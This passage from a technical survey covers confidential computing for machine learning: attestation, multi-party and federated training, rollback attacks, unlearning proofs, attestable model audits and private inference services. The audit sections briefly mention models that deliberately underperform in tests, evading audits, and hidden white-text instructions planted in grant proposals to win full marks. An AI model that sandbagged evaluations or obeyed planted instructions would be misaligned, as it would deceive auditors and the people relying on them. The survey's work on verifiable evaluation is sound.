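EnclaveX therefore attests the application as well as the virtual machine and the GPU. An attestation service running in its own TEE first checks the reports from the CPU and the GPU. A module in the guest operating system then hashes the machine learning program and signs the hash. The service releases the decryption keys only to a program on the customer's approved list, so an administrator who opens a session does not receive them. The guest operating system also blocks attempts to copy the program's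 memory.

"End-to-end" here means from the hardware up to the application, not from data preparation to later updates. The designers intend the system for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but they benchmarked only inference. Users also cannot learn from the attestation how the model that the program loads was trained.

Attesting the application in EnclaveX adds little time. Checking the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the application added 0.015 seconds. However, the test application did nothing except exit, and the verifier skipped some checks because the processor was a pre-production model and the software did not recognise all the GPU's measurements. EnclaveX adds no memory encryption inside the virtual machine, and its protection against the administrator depends on the guest operating system enforcing the rules.

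### From one server to a rack

Blackwell supports confidential computing on up to eight GPUs in a server. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends it to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security domain and encrypts the connections between them, so a model too large for eight GPUs could run or train without its data leaving the protected area. VentureBeat reported the system's announcement in January 2026, and NVIDIA now lists it as in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

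NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a model owner runs dedicated servers itself without having to trust the company that supplies them. This would suit an AI developer that wants to put its weights in someone else's data centre.

NVIDIA says the rack runs at close to its unencrypted speed, but gives no measurements. On Blackwell, splitting a model across more GPUs increased the overhead, which is a reason for caution. Attestation also becomes harder, because a customer must verify that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches are all genuine and belong to the same system. NVIDIA described this as a challenge in a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference.

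Trusted I/O, which Intel and AMD are adding to their processors, could also speed up each server. It lets an approved device read a virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the link. That would remove the bounce buffer and its software encryption. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver for Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers then.

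## Training with several data owners, and later updates

The hospital in the last section trained a model on its own scans, so it only had to hide them from the cloud provider. Suppose three hospitals pool their scans to train a model that a technology company designs. Each hospital has to hide its scans from the cloud provider, the company and the other two hospitals. The company wants to hide the model's weights, and perhaps its training method, from the hospitals and the provider. A TEE can hide all of this from the provider, but whether it protects the hospitals and the company from each other depends on the code inside it and who can inspect that code.

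### Three designs for a shared server

The simplest solution is to make all the training code public. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an SGX system that does this. Each owner reads the code, confirms through attestation that the enclave runs it, and only then sends a decryption key.

The host can still see which pages of memory an SGX enclave uses, and researchers have used this information to reconstruct images and words in documents. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore made their algorithms data-oblivious, meaning that they access memory in the same pattern whatever the data. For example, an ordinary program that looks up a risk score for a 62-year-old patient reads one row of a table, while an oblivious program reads every row and keeps the one it needs. Mo and colleagues' survey lists an overhead of only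 1–3% for this system on neural networks. Neural networks need few changes because they do nearly the same arithmetic for every input, but algorithms that branch on the data, such as decision trees, need more.

Public code does not suit a company that sells training as a service and keeps its methods secret. Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Chiron*, designed a system for one data owner and one such company. It works as follows:

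1. The customer confirms through attestation that the enclave contains a public sandbox and a standard machine learning library.
2. The company loads its secret code into the sandbox. Once that code asks for the customer's data, the sandbox cuts off its access to the network and to storage.
3. The secret code chooses the model's design and settings, and the public library builds and trains the model.
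4. If several enclaves share the work, they exchange weights at fixed intervals, so the timing of the messages does not depend on the data.
5. Chiron encrypts the finished model with the customer's key. The customer can query the model but cannot see its weights, and the company can do neither.

Training on 50,000 small images with Chiron took 4% to 20% longer than without protection. Hunt and colleagues estimated part of this overhead because no processor on sale had all the features they needed. The figure excludes the fixed intervals of step 4, which can reduce accuracy. With eight enclaves on one machine and the longest interval, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 88.3% without fixed intervals. For a larger test, the paper's text gives a slowdown of 16%, but its table shows Chiron finishing slightly sooner than the unprotected system.

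In Chiron, the secret code can also leak information to the company through the number of training rounds or the time training takes. Hunt and colleagues estimate that dozens of bits could escape this way, which is far too few to transmit a scan but enough to reveal whether a particular patient has a disease.

*Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) criticises Chiron for assuming that the company has no interest in the customer's data. This is a little unfair, since Chiron treats the company's code as hostile and confines it. But Chiron relies on only the data owner being able to query the model, which does not work when several owners train a model for someone else.

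Citadel splits the code into a public part and a secret part. The public code runs in a separate training enclave for each hospital, where it reads the scans and computes gradients. The company's secret code runs in an aggregator enclave, where it combines the gradients and updates the model. The hospitals can read the public code, but it contains only placeholders for the weights and settings. The training enclaves receive the actual values after attestation.

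Gradients can reveal the data behind them, so the secret code must receive only their total. A third enclave, which runs public code, sends each training enclave a random mask to add to its gradients, and the masks add up to zero. Suppose the three hospitals' gradients for one weight are 4, 7 and 1, and their masks are 20, −35 and 15. The aggregator receives 24, −28 and 16. These numbers reveal nothing about any single hospital, but their sum is 12, the true total. Alternatively, the training enclaves can add up the gradients among themselves and send the aggregator only the total. With 32 training enclaves, this shortened each round by 11% to 36%.

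Citadel took 9% to 73% longer than the same code outside SGX. The largest slowdown was for the largest model, with 15.9 million parameters, on machines with 112 MB of protected memory. Confidential GPUs can now train far larger models, but the hospitals would still need Citadel's separation of public and secret code because they don't trust the company.

Citadel does not stop the company from using the finished model for membership inference or from designing a model that memorises scans. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending the model straight to another enclave for deployment, so that the company never sees the weights, or asking a neutral body to inspect the design.

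### Federated learning and what updates reveal

In each round of federated learning, the participants (clients) train the current model on their own data, and the server averages the updated weights they send back.

The updates can expose the data almost directly. Take a model that predicts w · x + b and trains on a single example x. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, the gradients are

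∇w = δx and ∇b = δ

Dividing the first by the second gives x. If the server sees gradients of (6, 10) and 2, the input was (3, 5). The server can calculate the gradients by subtracting the model it sent from the one it gets back. The learning rate scales both gradients by the same amount, so it cancels out in the division.

Larger batches mix many examples, which makes reconstruction harder. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi et al., 2021) reports that reconstruction works best on batches of fewer than eight examples. Other information remains after the averaging. Clients receive a new version of the shared model every round and can search these versions for signs of a particular record or a private characteristic in other people's data.

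In PPFL, clients train inside TrustZone and the server averages their updates inside SGX. Because TrustZone has little memory, PPFL trains the model one layer at a time. Clients train the first layer, with a temporary classifier on top, until it stops improving. They then freeze that layer, add the next one and train it. Only the layer being trained and its classifier have to fit in protected memory.

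In tests of PPFL, data reconstruction attacks produced only noise, and membership inference attacks did no better than guessing. However, layers leave the TEE once they are trained, and the last layer can reveal whether a record was in the training data, so PPFL can keep that layer inside the clients' TEEs permanently.

PPFL used up to about 15% more processor time, 18% more memory and 21% more energy on the client. The survey lists only the 15%, which makes the system look faster than it is, because training every layer took at least three times as long as ordinary federated learning. When PPFL trained only the first few layers, it matched the usual accuracy in about half as many communication rounds, but a harder task may require training every layer.

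PPFL also assumes that everyone follows the agreed procedure. *Voltran* (2024) points out that PPFL does not consider poisoned updates and that it depends entirely on a single server enclave. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024) criticizes both PPFL and GradSec, a faster system based on the same idea, for not considering poisoned updates.

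SEAR, another SGX system, combines updates by a rule that tolerates some malicious clients. The median is a simple example. If three clients send 2, 3 and 100, the mean is 35 but the median is 3. Applying such a rule requires access to individual updates, which Citadel's masks hide. An enclave can examine them without showing them to the server's operator.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* describes a Google system that moves more of the work to the server. Server TEEs process the phones' encrypted data, so the phones don't need a TEE or enough memory to train a model. Google uses the system in production to compute anonymous statistics, not to train a shared model.

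### Checking a random sample of the training

A client may want the shared model without doing its part of the work. *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems* (2025) describes such "free riders", who train for fewer rounds than they promised, use a simpler model, or send made-up updates. Running all the training in a TEE would prevent this but might be slow. TrustFL (2020) lets the client train on an ordinary GPU and repeats part of the work in a TEE on the same machine.

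*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) explains how TrustFL works. The client saves the model after every round, hashes each saved copy, and then repeatedly hashes the hashes together in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The TEE stores the root, so the client cannot change any saved model unnoticed. After training, the TEE picks rounds at random, repeats them from the saved models and data, and compares the results with the client's. The survey reports that TrustFL takes about twice as long as unprotected training.

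If a client fakes a fraction p of its rounds and the TEE makes k independent checks, then

Pr(the client escapes) = (1 − p)ᵏ

If 10% of rounds are faked, the chance that 44 randomly chosen checks all miss them is 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097, or about 1%. The same 44 checks are enough for a thousand rounds or a million, so sampling can take much less computation than repeating every round.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

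- **The client commits first.** If it knew which rounds the TEE would check, it could do only those honestly.
- **The checks are independent.** TrustFL repeats several rounds in a row, which is less effective if the fakes are also in a row. Suppose a client fakes 1,000 consecutive rounds out of 10,000. If the TEE spends its 44 checks on four runs of 11 rounds, the client escapes about 65% of the time.
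- **Every check of a faked round exposes it.** GPUs and ordinary processors round numbers differently, so the TEE may have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide small changes among them. If a check recognises only half of the fakes it examines, the chance of escape rises from 1% to about 10%.
- **The data are sound.** Repeating a round on poisoned data gives the same poisoned result.

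A free rider has to fake many rounds to save much work, but a saboteur may need to corrupt only one. If one round in a run of 10,000 is corrupt, checking 44 different rounds has a 0.44% chance of finding it. For a 99% chance, the TEE would have to repeat 9,900 rounds.

A system called GINN therefore limits how much a single round can do. It uses gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient g that is longer than a limit c:

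g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

If the limit is low enough that an attacker must corrupt at least 100 of 10,000 rounds to do any harm, the TEE can reduce the attacker's chance of escaping detection to 1% with 459 checks. But too low a limit slows honest training, and Weng and colleagues note that developers have to adjust it together with the learning rate.

### Which version of the model is running?

Developers keep updating models after release, and each update starts from an earlier version. A customer needs to know that the developer started from the approved model and that the host is running the newest version.

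The launch measurement usually leaves out the weights, so the program has to hash them itself and include the hash in its signed report. The customer can then compare this hash with that of the approved model. A match shows that the weights were approved but not that they are the current version, because an older version was also approved once and its hash and signature are still valid.

SGX lets an enclave encrypt its files with a key that only the chip can produce, but Hunt and colleagues point out that this does not show whether a file is the latest. A host can keep the encrypted file for version 5 of a model and, after a restart, supply it in place of version 6. It might do this to restore a security flaw, a backdoor or a record that someone asked to delete. The host can also run two copies of the enclave and send some users to the old model.

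One defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave increases the counter with each new version and stores the number in the file, so an old file no longer matches the counter. Hunt and colleagues say these counters have limitations and are slow. In Chiron, the customer instead sends the model's expected hash with every query, and the enclave answers only if its model has that hash. This works for a single customer who knows which version is current, but users of a public service would need a trustworthy way to find out.

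The same problem can occur during training. Citadel saves the encrypted model to ordinary storage after each round, and the training enclaves fetch it from there. Its threat model excludes attacks that restore old versions, so Citadel itself does not stop the host from giving some enclaves an outdated model.

### Fine-tuning and personalisation

A company that fine-tunes a model often downloads the original from a public repository, which could supply the wrong file. Spoczynski and colleagues built Atlas, a framework that keeps signed records of the starting model, data and software, and tested it on fine-tuning two small language models. Anyone with the records can check which model a run started from, but to detect an old version they also need to know which record is the most recent.

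Spoczynski and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 10% for a system that fine-tunes language models inside SGX or TDX, so performance is not the main obstacle here.

Personalisation adapts a model to one user's data on that user's device, often by retraining only the last layers. DarkneTZ does this inside TrustZone. A developer can encrypt the starting model for the phone's TEE and have code inside the TEE check the model's hash before training.

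But the phone's owner controls its storage and can restore an earlier copy of the model. This does little harm if nobody else uses the model, unless the developer withdrew that version for safety reasons. It matters more if the phone sends its updates to a shared model, because the server then needs to know that the phone started from the current version. A design like TrustFL could check this by comparing the first saved model with the one the server sent out.

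### Proving that a model has forgotten a record

People can withdraw permission to use their data, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give them a right to deletion. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called unlearning. The person who requests it usually sees only the model's answers, so a dishonest provider could skip the unlearning, or retrain one copy of the model and keep serving another.

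Weng and colleagues designed a system called PoUL to prevent this. It builds on SISA, a training method that reduces the computation needed to delete a record. SISA divides the data into separate parts (shards), trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them one at a time, and saves a submodel after each. To delete a record, the provider has to retrain only the submodels from that record's slice onward. In a shard with six slices, that means two submodels if the record is in the fifth slice and all six if it is in the first.

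PoUL runs the training and the predictions in an SGX enclave. A deletion works like this:

1. The enclave holds a compact list of fingerprints of the records it may use. It removes the deleted record's fingerprint and signs the new list.
2. It discards every submodel that the record influenced and retrains them on the remaining data.
3. For each new submodel, it generates a secret random number, the seed, and computes H(model, seed). The submodel goes into ordinary storage with this hash, but the seed stays in the enclave.
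4. The enclave signs a statement that links the final submodel's hash to the new list. The provider publishes the hash.
5. When the data owner sends a test input, the enclave signs its answer together with the hash of the model that produced it. The owner can then check that the answer came from the retrained model.

The published hashes of the old and new models prove which model the deletion started from. The seeds stop the host from restoring an old submodel, because the enclave deletes the old seed and the old file then fails its check. This works while the enclave is running, but the seeds have to be saved to survive a restart. The host could then restore an old copy of them unless a counter or an outside party keeps track of the latest.

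The extra records took up about 3 MB for a shard of roughly 56,000 shopping records, and removing a fingerprint took 0.037 microseconds. Retraining accounted for nearly all the time. Weng and colleagues tested PoUL on a small network with two main layers and left GPUs for future work, so the results give little evidence about unlearning in large models.

PoUL proves that the answers come from a retrained model, but the provider may still have copies of the deleted record and the old model, which Weng and colleagues exclude from their threat model. The proof also depends on SGX, so the data owner has to trust the chip maker. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes using only cryptographic proofs instead, which removes the need for that trust. Weng and colleagues chose SGX because they considered such proofs less practical for heavy workloads such as machine learning.

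## Evaluating and auditing a model inside a trusted environment

An independent audit has to bring a model and a set of test questions together on one machine. Developers rarely hand over the weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. Auditors don't want to hand over the questions, because the developer could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of "mutual privacy".

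If auditors send their questions through the developer's online interface, the developer receives every question. Developers sign contracts and promise not to keep logs, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that these measures may not prevent accidental leaks. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. The public also wants the audit to prove that a published score belongs to the model people are using.

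### How an attestable audit works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that serves the developer, the auditor and the public. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test data and on the audit code, which puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The audit then runs as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation report.
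2. After checking the report, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted audit code and data. Neither can read what the other sends.
3. The TEE decrypts both uploads and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side cannot interfere with the measurements.
4. The audit code outputs a single overall result, such as a percentage.
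5. The TEE signs the result together with hashes of the model and the audit. It publishes this statement in a transparency log, a public record in which later changes can be detected, and shuts down.

The signed statement has this form:

statement = Sign(H(software image), H(model), H(audit code and data), result)

The signature has to cover the result. The paper's text includes the result in the signed data, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. If a developer copied the pseudocode exactly, the host might be able to attach a false score to a genuine signature.

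A second protocol covers the model's later use. The TEE that will serve the model downloads the audit statement and includes it in its own attestation report. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it and stops if the hash does not match the expected one. This check also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the answer to the user's question, the model's hash and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can give the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

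### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, quantised to store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; XSum, which tests news summarisation; and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model gives toxic answers. They then repeated the tests on three unprotected machines.

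| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than an unprotected processor with the same number of cores, but it cost roughly twice as much because it needed a larger machine and could not use half of that machine's cores. The lack of a GPU made a much bigger difference. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

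Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about 5x. Even that estimate looks too high, because confidential GPUs rarely lose more than half of their throughput.

The enclave did not noticeably change the scores. On 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences between the three processor runs.

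Quantisation is a bigger concern. The protocol lets a TEE certify that it made the quantised model from the full one, so a developer can have the quantised model audited and then serve the full one. The certificate does not show that the two models behave alike. In the reported tests, the quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full model 58.9%, although the tests also differed in context length.

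### An earlier system for certifying fairness

Park, Kim and Lim (2022), in *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing*, built a similar system for testing whether a model treats groups equally. An auditor running this test needs to know the race or sex of the people in the test data, which companies are often not allowed to use themselves. Data owners therefore send that information to a regulator's SGX enclave. A second enclave runs the test cases through the company's model, which is in its own enclave, and issues a certificate if the groups' results are close enough.

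One measure of fairness is the largest difference in error rates between any two groups, G. If a model is wrong about 12% of women and 10% of men, G is 0.02. An enclave can compute G correctly, but it cannot tell whether a data owner has lied about who belongs to which group. Park and colleagues therefore calculated how many people the smallest group must contain for the certificate to be reliable anyway:

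m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε − G − 2γ)², where γ = 2α / (β(1 − α) + α)

Here k is the number of groups, ε is the largest acceptable gap, and δ is the acceptable risk of certifying an unfair model. The fraction of false group labels is α, and β is the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest. For two groups with β = 0.67, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a measured gap of 0.02, the smaller group needs about 1,370 people if every label is true and about 3,475 if 0.5% of the labels are false. If more than roughly 1.35% are false, the term in brackets is no longer positive and no amount of data is enough.

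On five public datasets, SGX added 6% to 29% to the time needed to compute the fairness measures, but that time stayed well under a second. Predictions took 1.18 to 2.43 times as long. The models were small and built for tabular data, so these figures are a poor guide to the overhead for language models.

Customers can check a model's fairness certificate through the company's enclave and confirm it with the regulator. But the attestation does not cover the model's parameters, so the company could get a certificate for a fair model and then load a different model. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this problem by hashing the weights.

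### Auditing a model that scores grant proposals

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and the marking criteria secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the agency used the model it had declared and gave it the whole proposal.

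In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes hashes of the approved model, criteria and prompt in advance. When a proposal arrives, the agency hashes the file and removes hidden content, such as instructions to award full marks written in white text on a white page. It records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned text. The model then scores the text inside a TEE, which signs a time-stamped bundle of the scores and all the hashes. An appeals body can check the bundle, and a human panel makes the funding decision.

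The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so the appeals body has to repeat it on the original file to confirm that nothing else was removed. The agency might also control the list of approved hashes, which Bicakci calls a conflict of interest. It would be better for an independent body to keep the list. The paper describes no prototype and gives no measurements, so the scheme's overhead is unknown.

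### What an attested score proves

If the hardware is sound, an attested score proves that a particular program produced it from a particular model and dataset, so nobody can invent the score or attach it to another model. Relying on Nitro Enclaves means trusting Amazon, which both makes and hosts the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. But this gives an attacker more chances to steal the model's weights and the test questions, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough.

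The signature does not show that the test was good. In the MMLU run, the audit code counted unreadable answers as wrong, which gave a score of 51.4%; excluding them gives 57.4%. The unquantised model scored 58.9% with no example questions in the prompt, while its published score, with five examples, is 66.7%. A TEE would sign any of these numbers. Since the test is secret, the public sees only its hash and has to trust the auditor and regulator who approved the test.

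The signature also doesn't show that the model had never seen the questions. The TEE protects them during the audit, but they may have leaked earlier, for instance when the auditor tested an older model through an online interface. Tests that developers know in advance can be misleading. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) produced a model with a certified accuracy above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Ruling out earlier exposure requires evidence about the training data, which systems such as Laminator and PAL*M can provide through attestation.

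A developer can also choose which scores to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If 27 equally good models, each with a true score of 50%, took separate 500-question tests, the best would score about 54.5% by luck, and its attestation would be valid. To prevent this, the log would have to record every audit when it starts, so that a missing result is visible.

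Finally, a model may behave differently in use than it did during the audit. The same weights can give different answers with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools or safety filters. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in tests. Such a model has the same hash during the audit and afterwards, so it would pass the check on the served model.

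### Pilots with developers and government institutes

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between organisations, which the non-profit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used harmless stand-ins for the secret material, running GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset inside a confidential H100. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it, even though everyone was on the same call.

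A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published on 27 August, reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. One evaluator, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run on any model. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts to test for content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

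Both tests ran on a confidential H100 in Google's cloud and used OpenMined's software, PySyft, which runs code only after both sides approve it. Google did not want to reveal all of its code, and AVERI could not safely approve code it had not read. PySyft's intended solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions can, for example, add two matrices, but they cannot send data out.

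In the Gemini pilot, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, because it relies on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google also signs and verifies the attestation reports, and outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its measurement. The pilot protects well against accidental leaks into training data, but an evaluator who suspects Google of deliberate cheating still has to trust the company.

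In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them outside the enclave, so no attestation covers the score. The technical paper gives no scores and does not describe any check that customers are using the tested model.

More detailed audits need access to a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes an interface that would give evaluators this access without revealing the weights. The paper describes the confidential hardware as ready for production, but the interface is only a design.

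### What regulators accept as evidence

No regulator appears to have said it will accept an attested score as proof that a model meets a legal requirement. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future laws could endorse the technique, partly because developers, rather than regulators with small budgets, could then pay for the audits. NIST, the US federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep both sides' material private, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

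Existing rules may also miss inference, the stage at which a customer would check that the model in use is the one the auditor tested. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three use training compute to decide which models face extra duties, and Ansari finds that none of these thresholds creates a duty at inference.

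## Serving a deployed model from a trusted environment

Users of a deployed model have to send it their data. A phone assistant that summarises messages, for example, sends them to a server when the task is too hard for a model on the phone. Most services ask users to trust a promise about what the server logs and keeps. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders generally cannot check this promise, and that a provider may break it by accident, for instance when an update adds logging.

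A private inference service runs the model in a trusted environment, and the server must pass attestation before it can read a prompt. Apple and Google run such services for their devices. Meta's Private Processing does the same for AI features in WhatsApp, and Microsoft has developed confidential inferencing for Azure customers. In Apple's design, the user's device checks the attestation, while in Google's design, Google's own systems check it.

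### One prompt through Apple's service

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Its original servers use Apple's own chips and are not split between an untrusted host and a protected virtual machine. The whole server is the trusted environment, and administrators have no remote shell or debugger on it. Suppose an iPhone owner asks for a summary of a long email thread:

1. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the chosen model and its settings. Apple's load balancer suggests a small group of servers that are probably free.
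2. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. It accepts a server only if the measurements match a software release in a public transparency log.
3. The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key to the public key of each accepted server. The load balancer cannot decrypt either.
4. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
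5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the request and the answer. Each time it restarts, its security processor also picks new random keys for the data disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Apple's threat model includes attackers with physical access to a server, which most TEE vendors exclude. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks. If an attacker captures a server anyway, the small group in step 1 limits the damage. Suppose m of N servers are compromised and the load balancer in effect picks k at random for each request. Then

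Pr(a compromised server can decrypt the request) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

With 1,000 servers and groups of 20, one captured server could decrypt 2% of requests, and ten could decrypt about 18%. An attacker targeting one person's data cannot easily improve these odds, because the load balancer has no access to the requester's identity.

### Admitting users without identifying them

A service still has to turn away strangers and limit how often each device can use it. Apple and Google both do this with RSA blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. The server publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The device chooses a token t and a random number r, and the exchange is:

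- the device sends b = t · rᵉ mod n
- the server returns bᵈ mod n, which equals tᵈ · r mod n
- the device divides by r and keeps the signature tᵈ mod n

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 are enough for an example. With t = 5 and r = 2, the device sends 7 and gets back 28. It divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check it, because 14³ is 5 modulo 33. The signing server knows which device it dealt with, but it saw only 7 and 28. The device later presents 5 and 14, and nobody can link these to the earlier numbers.

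### Google's chain of trust

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A prompt goes from the user's phone through a relay to a frontend server, then to a second server that chooses a TPU. A third server checks the model's answer against Google's policies before the phone receives it. These three kinds of server run in TEEs on ordinary processors. Google describes the TPU machines as a "hardened" platform with protection comparable to a TEE.

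*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, reports that the phone's software contains a fixed public key and that an internal Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts only for a frontend server that has an authorisation token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation, and each server then relies on Borg Prime's tokens to recognise the next one. The phone therefore has to trust Google's check of Google's own machines, and does not compare a measurement with a public log.

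The audit took 100 working days and produced eleven findings, of which three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were for information only. Two of the medium-risk flaws could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, and the third could let an insider identify users by timing. The auditors did not review the AMD-based platform that runs the TEEs on ordinary processors.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as an organisation. Google could make Borg Prime authorise an altered frontend server that copied every prompt. The auditors consider some such power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a hidden way to get data out. This applies to Apple too, but if Apple changed only the software, its phones would refuse the new version until it appeared in the public log, where researchers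 could find it. At the time of the audit, outsiders had no comparable way to detect a change by Google.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days after it appears in the log, or sooner if Apple releases related updates. A phone may therefore send data to software that no outsider has examined yet, but Apple cannot later hide that the release existed. Researchers can run the software on a Mac in a virtual research environment. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also released some source code, including the code that creates and checks attestations.

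Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher used the environment to find a flaw that undermined the service's privacy guarantees. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that sets up the servers.

Google publishes only hashes of the programs its servers run, and a hash does not show what a program does. The auditors found that only people with access to Google's internal systems could complete the check. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to pay researchers for finding flaws.

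In 2026 Apple began running some of its own requests on Google's cloud, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that iPhones will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine used. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one malicious or broken chip is not enough to defeat it. Apple phased in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests lacked some of them.

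| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips | Intel TDX, NVIDIA confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device, against a public log | The user's device, which accepts only software approved by Apple | Google's internal systems |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production image and some source code | Every binary, and live servers in a research mode, as promised by Apple | Hashes of the programs; in 2025, a full check required internal access |
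| Outside review | Bug bounties and an examination of server set-up | Bug bounties, with details promised for later in 2026 | NCC Group's audit, with eleven findings |

### When the service has to remember

Deleting everything after each answer works only for inference. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted before Apple's launch that Apple could not keep its promise to do so if it also used the system for training, because a trained model retains information about its training data.

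Assistants that remember earlier conversations create the same difficulty. In November 2025, Google stated that its service discarded user data at the end of a session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reported this in September as a plan. Users of such a feature depend on the service to protect stored data as well as delete it. The service also has to stop the host from restoring an old copy, such as one that still contains data the user deleted.

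### Releasing the weights

Apple and Google run their own models, so their documents mostly cover the user's data. Apple protects its model files against tampering the same way it protects the operating system. A company that runs its model on someone else's servers also has to keep the weights secret from the host. It can store them encrypted and release the key only to servers that pass attestation, as the hospital in the first section did with its scans. Each server then decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to its confidential GPU.

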